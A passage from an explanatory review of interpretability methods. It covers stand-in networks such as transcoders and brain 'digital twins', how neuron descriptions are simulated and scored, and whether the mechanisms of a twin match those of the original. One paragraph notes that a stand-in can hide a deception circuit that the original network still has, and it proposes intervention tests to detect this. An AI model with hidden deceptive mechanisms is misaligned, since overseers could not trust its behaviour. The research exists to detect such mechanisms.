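Chatzoudis and colleagues used these connections to estimate how much each layer contributes to the final one. When they removed the highest-scoring contribution for each image, accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 80.5% to 74.9%. When they kept only the four highest-scoring contributions, it was 80.6%. They conclude that the scores faithfully identify the most important layers. The experiment shows which contributions matter inside the stand-in, but these may not be the ones that matter in the original network.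 Ordinary transcoders, which have no connections between layers, preserved accuracy about equally well in the replacement tests, even though the final layer's output comes from different sources in them. The replacement tests therefore can't show which kind of stand-in is closer to the original in this respect.

This matters for AI safety because researchers hope to use stand-ins to look for dangerous mechanisms. Barez and colleagues give the example of a search that finds no circuit for deception in the stand-in. The original might still contain one, since a stand-in can match its outputs without sharing its mechanisms. The stand-in may also have matched the original well only on the inputs the researchers tried.

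One remedy Barez and colleagues suggest is to compare what happens when researchers interfere with the two networks. In an interchange intervention, researchers run a network on one input, save an internal value, and insert it while the network processes another input. In the example above, when a is 3 and b is 5, the original's hidden unit has the value 2 and the stand-in's has the value 0. Inserting these values while a is 5 and b is 3 makes the original return 5 + 2 = 7 and the stand-in return 3 + 0 = 3. Ordinary inputs could never reveal this difference. Researchers could also train a stand-in to match the original under such interventions, but they would first have to decide which parts of the two networks correspond.

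## Neurons simulated from a verbal description

A simulator predicts a unit's activation for each image from a verbal description of the unit, such as "responds to snow", without being fitted to that unit's activations. Unlike a twin's errors, which come from the twin itself, a simulator's errors are most likely due to the description, because the same simulator is used for every unit. Researchers therefore use simulators mostly to score descriptions, and seldom as working copies of units. This test is stricter than the one Lad and colleagues used for cortical neurons, which counted only the best of 15 pictures, because a simulator must also predict weak and absent responses.

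### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method for GPT-2 XL, a language model whose units have an activation for every word or piece of a word. GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a unit, together with the activations, and wrote a short description of the unit. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the unit's activation at each word of new passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations across ten passages, five with the unit's strongest activations and five chosen at random.

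The team produced descriptions and scores for about 300,000 units. Most descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did, according to AI Singapore's repost of the announcement (2024).

### Weighted concepts for vision units

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, extended simulation to image classifiers. They first tested how much a unit's strongest activations matter to the network by switching off each unit of ResNet-50 in turn and measuring the change in accuracy and loss on 50,000 photographs. On average, the 15 photographs that activated a unit most accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, and the top tenth for 31%. Many existing methods based their descriptions on only a few top images, so the descriptions left out most of a unit's effect.

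A linear explanation is instead a short list of concepts with weights. The simulated activation for image x is

s(x) = w₁ P(c₁ | x) + w₂ P(c₂ | x) + …

where P(c | x) is the probability that the image contains concept c. SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, supplies these probabilities for a list of about 8,400 concepts. A regression then finds the concepts that best predict the unit's activations. A search adds them one at a time, up to ten, and stops when no candidate raises the correlation on validation images by more than 0.02. Units in ResNet-50's last block needed 4.7 concepts on average. This is close to a task-driven twin, except that there are very few features and each has a name.

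A larger SigLIP model acts as the simulator and estimates the probabilities again. Oikarinen and Weng kept the two models separate because a model that both writes and reads a description could make the same mistake about a concept both times and still get a high score. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead uses one language model, Gemma4-12b, for both tasks and gives it captions of image patches to work from.

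The table gives average scores for the last block of ResNet-50 on 10,000 new photographs.

| Method | Form of the description | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | A phrase about the top images | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | One concept | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | One concept | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Linear explanation from dataset labels | 4.4 weighted concepts | 0.29 | 0.043 |
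| Linear explanation from SigLIP | 4.7 weighted concepts | 0.38 | 0.073 |

Ablation scoring applies the replacement test to the simulated activation, after rescaling it, and measures the change in the network's loss:

α = 1 − Σ |L_sim − L| / Σ |L_mean − L|

Here L is the intact network's loss on an image, L_sim is the loss with the simulated activation, and L_mean is the loss with the unit fixed at its average. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than the fixed average scores 0.

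The ablation scores are far lower than the correlations largely because the two measures use different scales. If the change in loss is proportional to the error in the activation, a simulation with correlation ρ leaves about √(1 − ρ²) of the error from using the fixed average, so α should be roughly 1 − √(1 − ρ²). For the best method this gives 0.07, which matches the measured score. By the same calculation, an ablation score of 0.5 would require a correlation of 0.87.

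The correlations are also low, with the SigLIP explanations averaging between 0.22 and 0.50 across five networks. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for 14% of the variance in a unit that has no noise, whereas Wang and colleagues' median mouse twin captured about 42% of the explainable variance. The units and images differ, but the gap roughly indicates how much a few named concepts leave out.

### A unit that fires for snow and for dogs

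A description based on the images that most activate a unit can miss its other roles. Unit 136 in ResNet-50's last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but many of its weaker activations come from dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng's method found both roles, while the earlier methods they tried described only snow and skiing.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, a simplified version of this unit fires equally strongly for 50 images of snow and 50 of dogs. It does not fire for the other 900, which include 150 images of other animals. No image shows both snow and an animal.

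| Description | Images it covers | Precision: share of these that make the unit fire | Recall: share of firing images it covers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 50 | 100% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Snow or dogs | 100 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Snow or any animal | 250 | 40% | 100% | 0.58 |

"Snow" is right every time it predicts firing but misses half of the firing. Its correlation is

(1,000 × 50 − 50 × 100) / √(50 × 950 × 100 × 900) = 0.69

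which is well above the average for any method in the earlier table. So a description can do very well by current standards and still leave out half of what a unit responds to.

The omission is harder to detect if dogs activate the unit less strongly, as they do in the real network. With activations of 10 for snow and 4 for dogs, the correlation for "snow" rises to 0.93. A test limited to the top 50 images would show no error. Adding a few random images, as Bills and colleagues did, helps only a little, because five random images have a 77% chance of including no dogs, in which case "snow" would get a perfect score.

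### High scores for unfaithful descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked whether the best GPT-4 descriptions were as good as their scores suggested. They sampled 300 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of the GPT-2 XL units reached. For each description, they put words that fitted it into new sentences and recorded whether the unit fired. They also collected passages that made the unit fire and checked whether the description covered them.

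Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One unit, described as firing for days of the week, didn't fire for "Thursday" in a test sentence but did fire in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Even within this group, descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores were no more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

Huang and colleagues explain the discrepancy using the example of a unit that fires only for "2000" but is described as firing for "2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but testing on random passages reveals the error only if one of them contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, there is a 99.5% chance that none of five random passages will.

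They also tested whether the described units do what their descriptions suggest. In one kind of task, the model completes "The year after 2023 is". If some units carry the year, inserting their activations from a sentence about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. In most tasks, units chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as units chosen at random. Units chosen by their measured activations had much more effect, so the network did contain units that mattered, but the descriptions mostly failed to identify them. The team found no task in which changing a single unit was enough. Even a perfect description of one unit might therefore explain little of the network's behaviour.

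### Which scores pass a sanity check

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 ways of scoring a description by taking one that fits and making it worse in two ways, each of which should lower a sound score. The missing-labels test removes the concept's label from a random half of the images that contain it, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, which makes the description too broad.

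Only five scores did so reliably, on more than 90% of units in every test:

- correlation
- cosine similarity
- the F1 score, which combines precision and recall
- intersection over union, the number of images that both match the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either
- the area under the precision-recall curve

Recall alone never fell when the team added wrong labels. Most human studies rely on recall, since they ask people to look at a unit's top images and say whether the description fits them. Precision alone often did not fall when labels were missing. Accuracy failed both tests because most images neither contain the concept nor activate the unit. In the example of snow and dogs, a description of something that appears in none of the images would be 90% accurate, while "snow or any animal" would be 85% accurate.

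The choice of images mattered as much as the formula. When the team added wrong labels, correlation fell for 99.9% of units if it was computed on all the images, but for only 60% if half were top images and half were random. This supports Huang and colleagues' account of why GPT-4's scores were too high.

Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing is a minimum requirement. The missing-labels test also deletes labels at random, including some from the images that activate a unit most strongly. But the missing half of unit 136's description applies mostly to weaker activations, where even correlation is less sensitive.

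### People in place of the simulator

A person can read a description and mark the images that fit it, but this is expensive when the images have to cover the unit's whole range. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues cut the estimated cost of checking 1,000 descriptions from $108,000 to $720.

Most of the saving came from the choice of images. A random sample might contain no image of a rare concept, so the team favoured images that strongly activated the unit and that SigLIP matched to the description. They then weighted the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. Raters also made mistakes, and in a pilot study they were wrong 13% of the time. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a concept, a rater with that error rate would mark about 9 of them correctly and about 129 others by mistake. The team therefore combined two raters'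 answers with a prior probability from SigLIP.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared five methods on 100 random units from ResNet-50 and 100 from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Linear explanations did best even when limited to one concept, with average correlations of 0.21 and 0.24. MAIA, a language-model agent that runs its own experiments on a unit, averaged 0.13 and 0.15. They suggest that such methods focus on the images that activate a unit most and produce descriptions that are too specific. They also found the agents' descriptions less consistent.

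SigLIP helped to interpret the answers, so these scores are not purely human judgements. With the same low prior for every image, the linear explanations scored 0.18 and 0.15, still the best result for each network.

### Whether the description depends on the images

A method may also describe the same neuron differently when given different images. To measure this, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw 100 new sets of images from the original set, with repeats allowed, and find the best concept for each new set. They then list the concepts from most to least frequent, stopping once the list covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable results than CLIP-Dissect, whose descriptions included abstract words such as "bibliographic".

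Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chance that the list contains the right concept. The proof assumes that one candidate fits the unit better than the others by a fixed margin. In the simplified example, "snow" and "dogs" fit equally well, so the guarantee wouldn't apply. The procedure would still be useful, since some runs would return "snow" and others "dogs", and the list would probably include both. If snow activated the unit much more strongly than dogs, every run could return "snow", and the result would be perfectly stable but would leave out "dogs".

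### Checking a description with new pictures

Researchers can also skip the simulator and test a description on the unit itself. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* does this in three steps:

1. Select units that have a clear preference, judged by how far their strong activations exceed their median, and take the top 20 images for each.
2. Crop these images to the part that activates the unit, group similar crops, and match each group to concepts from a list.
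3. Generate pictures of each concept and count how many activate the unit more strongly than 99% of real photographs do.

For one unit in ResNet-18, a smaller network, 98% of the pictures of a "curly dense coat" passed, but only 26% of the pictures of "small round beards" did. Both ideas had come from the unit's top images, so the third step revealed a mistake that looking at those images had not.

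On ResNet-50, the average pass rate was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this lead arises because the procedure discards descriptions with below-average pass rates before averaging the rest. Without that step, the rate was 73%. Results also depend on the image generator. For a network trained on satellite images, which look very different from the generated pictures, the rate was 75%.

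The pass rate measures precision but not recall. In the simplified example, "snow" would score 100% no matter how many dogs also made the unit fire. Grouping the top 20 images can reveal a second role only if some of them show it, and for a unit like 136 they might all show snow. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a useful complementary check, which looks at images that activate the unit but that the description doesn't cover, such as the dogs in the snow example.

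Other methods use the unit's activations to improve the description. In *LINE* (2026), a language model suggests concepts, an image generator draws them, and the unit's activations guide the next suggestions. For one unit, this changed the label from "pool table" to "weightlifting". *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) writes several descriptions for each unit of a language model and revises them separately, which raised the average scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. It scores each description against the text that description is meant to explain, so the results can't be compared with scores for a whole unit.

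### The sentence, the simulator or the unit

A low score can mean that the description is wrong, that the simulator misapplied it, or that no short description could capture what the unit does. Oikarinen and Weng think the last of these is a large part of the problem.

The simulator has some effect on the score. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced SigLIP with the older CLIP and kept the same descriptions, the average score for their best method on ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30. Their simulator also scores whole images, which puts it at a disadvantage in early layers, where units respond to small local patterns.

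Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) also had trouble predicting location in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, a study of LLaVA, which answers questions about images. GPT-4o couldn't identify which patches of an image would activate a unit, so they used Grounded SAM 2, a program that outlines whatever matches a text, and predicted an activation of 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. Descriptions of visual units scored only 0.16, while descriptions written from random images, rather than the images that activated the unit most, scored 0.14. This suggests that this simulator's scores barely distinguish good descriptions from poor ones.

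Still, a better simulator probably wouldn't close most of the gap for image classifiers. The human raters in the crowdsourced study also gave low scores, and they ranked linear explanations first, as SigLIP did. The raters' mistakes account for some of the shortfall, but the team had corrected for these as far as it could.

Many descriptions are vague, so it isn't always possible to tell the simulator's mistakes from the description's. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions. One description was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza toppings or all Italian food. A simulator has to use one interpretation, and another reader might use a different one.

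The evidence is clearer that one concept is often too few to describe a unit. On ResNet-50, linear explanations scored 0.24 with a single concept and 0.38 with several. A larger vocabulary of 20,000 common words didn't help, scoring 0.36. Some units may need a different kind of description. *What is Missing?* (2026) deals with units that respond to the absence of a concept, which a description of the form "responds to X" cannot express.

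The best evidence that the choice of unit matters comes from Oikarinen and Weng, who compared two sets of units in the same layer of ViT-B/16 using the same images, explainer and simulator. Units in the MLP averaged 0.35, while units in the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, averaged 0.15. Nothing in the design of the residual stream encourages the network to give each unit a separate meaning, so a single unit there may be no more meaningful than a random mixture of units.

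Some MLP units scored above 0.9, so the method can succeed when a unit has a simple role. About 5% of the MLP units in that layer had no role at all, since they never activated on any test image. In a larger transformer, ViT-L/16, every MLP unit in the last block was inactive, and deleting the block had no effect on accuracy.

Oikarinen and Weng expect the features found by sparse autoencoders to be easier to describe than single units, because the training encourages each feature to have one meaning. An example from *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* shows that the meaning may still be hard to find. On a scale of 0 to 10, one feature had an activation of 5 for an image patch captioned as a grassy field and 6 for one captioned as a cloudy sky. The patches came from a collection of bird photographs, so the feature might respond to background without a bird in it, but neither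 caption mentions the absence of a bird.

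## Whether a twin's inner workings match the original's

A twin of a brain cell can match the cell's responses but compute them by different steps, as can a model that replaces part of an artificial network. This problem is harder to deal with in the brain, because experimenters usually see only some of the cells and few of the connections between them.

Take a cell that receives an input x and feeds half of its own activity back to itself. Its activity h starts at zero and changes at each step to

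h ← x + ½h

With a steady input x, the response h is x after one step, 1.5x after two and 1.75x after three. A twin with no feedback could match the final response by multiplying the input by 1.75. A recording of every step would reveal the difference, because that twin's response doesn't build up. But another twin without feedback could match all three steps by adding the current input, half the previous input and a quarter of the one before that. This twin would fail only if someone interfered with the cell. Blocking the cell's feedback cuts its final response from 1.75x to x, a change the twin can't reproduce because it has no feedback to block.

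More detailed recordings therefore rule out some wrong mechanisms, but not all. Only experiments can show how often a model that predicts well has the wrong mechanism.

### Recovering a known design

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) used artificial networks in place of the brain so that they would know the inner workings of the system being copied. They used six image classifiers. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, while CORnet-S is recurrent, meaning it has feedback connections. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 combines information from different patches of the image through fully connected layers.

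Each network served in turn as the target, in place of the brain. The team sampled 3,000 units from each of the target's layers and used ridge regression to predict their activations from the features of all six candidates, on 3,200 images of synthetic objects. One candidate always had the same design as the target but had started training from different random weights, except for the MLP-Mixer, where it was an exact copy. A candidate's score was the median correlation across units, using its best-performing layer. If high scores identify the right mechanism, the matching design should always have scored highest.

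The candidate with the matching design had the highest median score for most target layers, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a candidate with the wrong design scored higher. The most worrying confusion was between ResNet18 and CORnet-S, because a researcher recording from ResNet18 could have concluded from the scores that it had recurrent connections, which it doesn't. In some other layers, the matching design's lead was not statistically significant, even with 3,000 units and no noise.

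Neuroscientists have used prediction scores to draw conclusions of this kind. Han and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Kohitij Kar and colleagues argued for recurrent connections in the brain's object-recognition pathway, partly because recurrent networks predicted its neurons' responses better. The scores are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may well be right.

To measure how clearly the scores singled out the right design, the team defined an identifiability index:

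index = (s_match − s_other) / (s_match + s_other)

Here s_match is the matching design's score and s_other is the average score of the wrong designs. If these are 0.80 and 0.70, the index is 0.10 / 1.50, or 0.07. An index of 0 means that the matching design scored the same as the average wrong one. A positive index doesn't guarantee that the matching design scored highest. If it scores 0.80 and the five wrong designs score 0.82, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60, the index is 0.11, even though one wrong design scored higher.

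For every target network, the index was higher with synthetic objects, ImageNet photographs or pictures collected from the web than with images of texture and noise. This was true even in the early layers, which correspond roughly to V1 and V2. Yet Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks models by how well they predict recordings from primates, uses the texture and noise images to compare models of those two areas. Part of the difference may come from set size, since there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 of each other kind. The index was also higher in deeper layers, so scores were least informative about the early ones.

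Han and colleagues also used a second measure, centred kernel alignment, which compares whole layers by checking whether images that produce similar responses in one layer also do so in the other. The matching design always scored highest, though sometimes only narrowly, and its lead grew when the team included every unit in the layer. Recording from more neurons should therefore make the right design easier to identify. But this measure needs a population of units, so it doesn't work for a twin of a single cell.

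Even a researcher who records from many cells is unlikely to have the brain's exact design among the candidates, so the team also tested whether scores could identify the general type of network. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 vision transformers, none of them identical to the target. With ridge regression, the two types differed significantly for most layers, but not for 3 layers of VGG13, 6 of ResNet34 and 1 of ViT-L/16. Even where the difference was significant, networks of the same type varied so much that a study comparing one of each could easily have favoured the wrong type.

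Real recordings separate the candidate networks even less. Across a wide range of networks, scores on Brain-Score's recordings from V2, V4 and IT had a standard deviation below 0.03. AlexNet predicted the macaque brain at least as well as it predicted another AlexNet, so even the right design may be unable to score higher by this method. Thobani and colleagues' mapping, which accounts for the activation function, might leave more room for improvement. V1 was an exception. The networks that scored highest there had known properties of V1 built in, so scores can sometimes reward a more realistic design.

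### Eight twins of the same recordings

Lima and colleagues compared eight twins of mouse V1. These are closer to ordinary practice because they were trained on recordings from real brains, those of three mice running freely in an arena. Each twin takes five frames of video and uses a visual encoder to reduce each frame to 108 numbers. A recurrent stage then combines the frames, and a readout predicts each neuron's response. The twins differ only in the design of their encoders.

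The team froze the trained twins and tested how well a simple linear classifier could use their internal activity for three visual tasks. The classifier had to identify the orientation of a grating from the encoder's output, and to detect a faint target and tell which way a field of dots was moving from the recurrent stage's activity. Guessing would score 0.125 for orientation and about 0.5 for the other two tasks. The table shows two pairs of twins, including the pair mentioned in the introduction. Within each pair, the twins predicted neurons almost equally well.

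| Encoder | Prediction of neurons | Orientation | Contrast | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer CNN | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 0.557 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.506 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.545 |

Which twin is better can depend on what is measured. The twin with a RegNet encoder did much better on orientation, while the one with an AlexNet encoder did better on motion. Both differences are larger than the variation between runs of the same design.

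Some of the difference in orientation scores between the CNN and SqueezeNet twins may be due to chance. The team trained each design three times from different random weights, and the SqueezeNet twin's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.091. The classifier also had access only to the encoder, and a twin could still compute orientation in its recurrent stage. If so, the two twins would differ more in where they compute orientation than in whether they do.

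Lima and colleagues also treated each of the encoder's 108 outputs as a cell and measured its response to gratings. Most twins had units with moderate orientation selectivity and a preference for broad stripes, much like cells in mouse V1, although the twins weren't trained to have these properties. The mix of units varied with the encoder. Twins also differed in the contrast at which a typical unit reached half its maximum response, and this contrast had a correlation of 0.83 with how well they detected faint targets.

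The third comparison concerned population geometry, which describes how a population's activity is spread over different patterns. The team found the independent patterns in each twin's recurrent stage, ranked them by variance and fitted

variance of pattern k ∝ k^(−α)

If α is 1, the tenth pattern has a tenth of the first one's variance, and if α is 2, it has only a hundredth, so a few patterns dominate. In mouse V1, α is close to 1. The twins generally had a higher α, but those that predicted neurons better tended to have values closer to the mouse's (the correlation between α and the prediction score was −0.81).

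Better predictors were therefore more like the mouse in several ways that the training didn't require. However, these are trends across only eight designs, and they don't hold everywhere. In 2025 Dario Liscai and colleagues studied the geometry of twins' predicted responses rather than their internal activity. They found that this geometry could differ from V1's even when the twins predicted single neurons well. Training the twins to have a more realistic geometry made their predictions less accurate.

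### Inside the mouse foundation model

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined Wang and colleagues' mouse model stage by stage. They showed it drifting gratings and flowing patterns, recorded its units' responses much as a physiologist would, and compared these with earlier recordings from mouse retina and V1. The table gives the average of four standard similarity measures.

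| Stage of the model | Similarity to retina | Similarity to V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder layers | 0.26–0.33 | 0.21–0.32 |
| Recurrent stage | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Readout features | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Final output | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The model's recurrent stage was the most similar to both the retina and V1. If the model's stages followed the mouse's visual pathway, the encoder should be the part most like the retina. The encoder also contained a group of units that responded strongly to every stimulus, and the retina has no such cells. The cortex has some weakly selective cells, but they are inhibitory and don't form a separate group.

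The readout features also differed from V1 cells when the team arranged units by how they responded over time. The V1 cells formed a continuum, while the readout features fell into separate clusters, each with nearly uniform responses. The model's final output, which combines these features, formed a continuum too. The model therefore seems to fit each neuron by mixing many specialised features, and Bertram and colleagues call it only a "partial digital twin".

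They suggest adding recurrence to the early layers and reducing the number of readout features, but they did not train such a model, so its accuracy is unknown. Some of the mismatch may also arise because the recordings came from an earlier study, not from the mice used to train the model. That difference can't explain the unselective units in the encoder, which have no counterpart in the retina or cortex. The model's first layer also scored as highly similar to the brain on one of the four similarity measures, apparently because repetitive stimuli produced repetitive activity in it, so a high similarity score can be as misleading as a high prediction score.

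### Whether refitting gives the same description

Researchers also use the readout weights as a description of each neuron. Neurons with similar weights should respond to similar things, so groups of neurons with similar weights might correspond to cell types. This works only if a second twin, fitted to the same recordings from different random starting weights, produces the same groups.

Equal predictions don't guarantee matching inner workings. Suppose a core supplies a curve feature and a texture feature, and three neurons have the weights shown below. A second core supplies the same features but makes the texture feature ten times larger, so each texture weight becomes ten times smaller to keep the predictions the same.

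| Neuron | Curve and texture weights, first twin | Curve and texture weights, second twin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 3 | 2 and 0.3 |
| B | 3 and 3 | 3 and 0.3 |
| C | 2 and 6 | 2 and 0.6 |

The twins predict identical responses to every image. In the first twin, neuron A is closest to B, at a distance of 1, while C is 3 away. In the second, A is closest to C, at a distance of 0.3. A researcher would group A with B using the first twin and with C using the second.

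*Learning to cluster neuronal function* measures agreement between refitted twins with the adjusted Rand index. It counts the pairs of neurons that are together in both groupings and corrects for chance:

ARI = (shared pairs − expected by chance) / (maximum − expected by chance)

The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Small changes in grouping can lower it sharply. Suppose ten neurons fall into two groups of five in one twin, and one neuron from each group trades places in a refitted twin. Of the 20 pairs that shared a group before, 12 still do, compared with 8.9 expected by chance. The index is (12 − 8.9) / (20 − 8.9), or 0.28, even though eight of the ten neurons stayed in the same group.

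Standard twins of mouse V1 have produced low scores and no clear clusters. In earlier work, Polina Turishcheva and colleagues found that readouts that split "what" from "where" predicted responses less accurately than readouts that sample a single point, but gave more consistent groups. The twin that predicts best may therefore not give the most reproducible description of a neuron.

The 2025 paper adds a term to the training loss that pulls the readout weights into clusters. This made the groups more consistent across refits without reducing accuracy much, in mouse and primate data covering the retina, V1 and V4. The retina is a useful check because biologists already know that its cells come in distinct types.

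More consistent groups don't prove that V1 has distinct cell types, since the added term rewards clusters whether or not the cells form them. Low consistency doesn't necessarily mean that a twin is poor, either. If V1 cells form a continuum, any boundary between groups is arbitrary, and it could fall in different places in two good twins. A fairer test would compare each neuron's nearest neighbours in the two twins, because that doesn't require boundaries.

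### Anatomy and wiring

The best evidence that the readouts describe something real comes from anatomical measurements that were not used to train the twins. The MICrONS dataset includes the responses and detailed anatomy of more than 70,000 neurons. Anatomists had classified excitatory neurons into types without using their responses to images. Wang and colleagues found that their model, trained only on responses and behaviour, could accurately classify the neurons into these types. Related studies used the model to predict the shape of neurons' dendrites (the branches that receive input) and which neurons had synapses with each other.

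In their 2025 study of synapses, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used the twins to separate what each neuron responds to from where its receptive field lies. They then compared connected pairs of neurons with unconnected pairs. Two neurons can connect only where the axon of one comes close to a dendrite of the other, so the comparison included unconnected pairs that had come close enough.

Neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected, both within and between layers and visual areas. After the team controlled for how close the axons and dendrites came, similarity in what the neurons responded to still predicted synapses, but similarity in receptive field position did not. Neurons receiving input from the same cell also resembled one another more than the tendency of similar neurons to connect would alone predict. Recurrent networks trained on a simple classification task developed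 both patterns, and removing connections between similar units harmed the networks more than removing random connections.

Errors in the twins are unlikely to have produced this result. The twins had no information about the wiring, so random errors in how they described neurons should have weakened the relation between those descriptions and the wiring. Errors shared by neighbouring cells could exaggerate the relation, for instance if light from one cell leaked into another's recording. Comparing pairs whose axons and dendrites came equally close reduces this risk.

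However, the result doesn't show that the model works like the cortex internally. Each modelled neuron has its own readout from the shared core, and none sends signals to another. The twins therefore helped to reveal a rule about connections between neurons without having such connections themselves. Similarly, Bertram and colleagues found that the readout features look unlike V1, which is compatible with the success in predicting cell types. Unrealistic features can still describe accurately what a cell responds to, and that may be enough to predict its type.

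### Whether prediction leads to explanation

Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars because they expect models trained on brain data to keep improving as the datasets grow. The Transmitter reports that Bing Wen Brunton, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, who leads work on NeuroAI at the Amaranth Foundation, debated such models in *The Journal of Neuroscience* on 11 November 2026. They debated whether models that predict brain activity will help to explain it, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body.

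Brunton has argued that the future of NeuroAI, the field that combines neuroscience and AI, lies in models that include the body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* supports this view with the example of a dead trout, whose body undulates in flowing water and can surge upstream towards a rock. A network trained to reproduce a trout's swimming might therefore learn to control movements that the living fish's body and the current produce without the brain. It could then predict the swimming very accurately but be completely wrong about how the brain works.

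The essay also objects to models in which information flows only from the eye to the cortex. Most of the input to the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the retina and V1, comes from places other than the retina, including V1 itself. The objection applies to visual twins too. Wang and colleagues' model takes eye position and running speed as inputs, but its predicted responses never move the eyes or the legs, so they can't change what the animal sees next. The model can't explain how seeing and moving affect each other, however well it predicts the response to a given video.

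Mineault is more optimistic about AI in *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026), which credits advances in AI with helping to give neuroscientists better models for understanding the human brain. The taxonomy of digital twins that Mineault and colleagues proposed in 2024 also accounts for the body by including embodied twins.

The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* gives a reason to expect these models to do more than predict. Different samples of neurons from the same population show the same collective patterns of activity, and these patterns recur across individuals and related tasks. A model trained on many animals can therefore learn what they have in common, which no single recording would show. The wiring study supports this, because it used a model trained on several mice to find a rule simple enough to state in a sentence.

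Sceptics reply that people still had to find the rule. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* describes explanation as compressing a large dataset into an idea small enough to teach and to use elsewhere. Its example is a model of decision-making in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. Researchers developed the model to explain people's choices, and it later explained why some neurons gradually increase their firing before a decision. The essay also cites a 2025 study in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict planetary orbits. The network predicted them well, but when the team adapted it to predict forces, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

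On the first question, the evidence from mice gives limited support to Mineault's optimism. A predictive model has already helped researchers explain something about the cortex, but they used it as a measuring instrument and did not infer the explanation from the model's inner workings. Brunton's concern about the body remains untested for visual twins, because they are not yet part of models in which vision guides movement.

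The fruit fly may offer a fairer test of both views. Researchers have wiring diagrams of its brain and nerve cord, and are building virtual flies with realistic bodies. They could train one model on the fly's neural activity alone and another, attached to a simulated body, on the same activity, then compare each model's internal connections with the diagrams. This would repeat Han and colleagues' experiment on a real nervous system.
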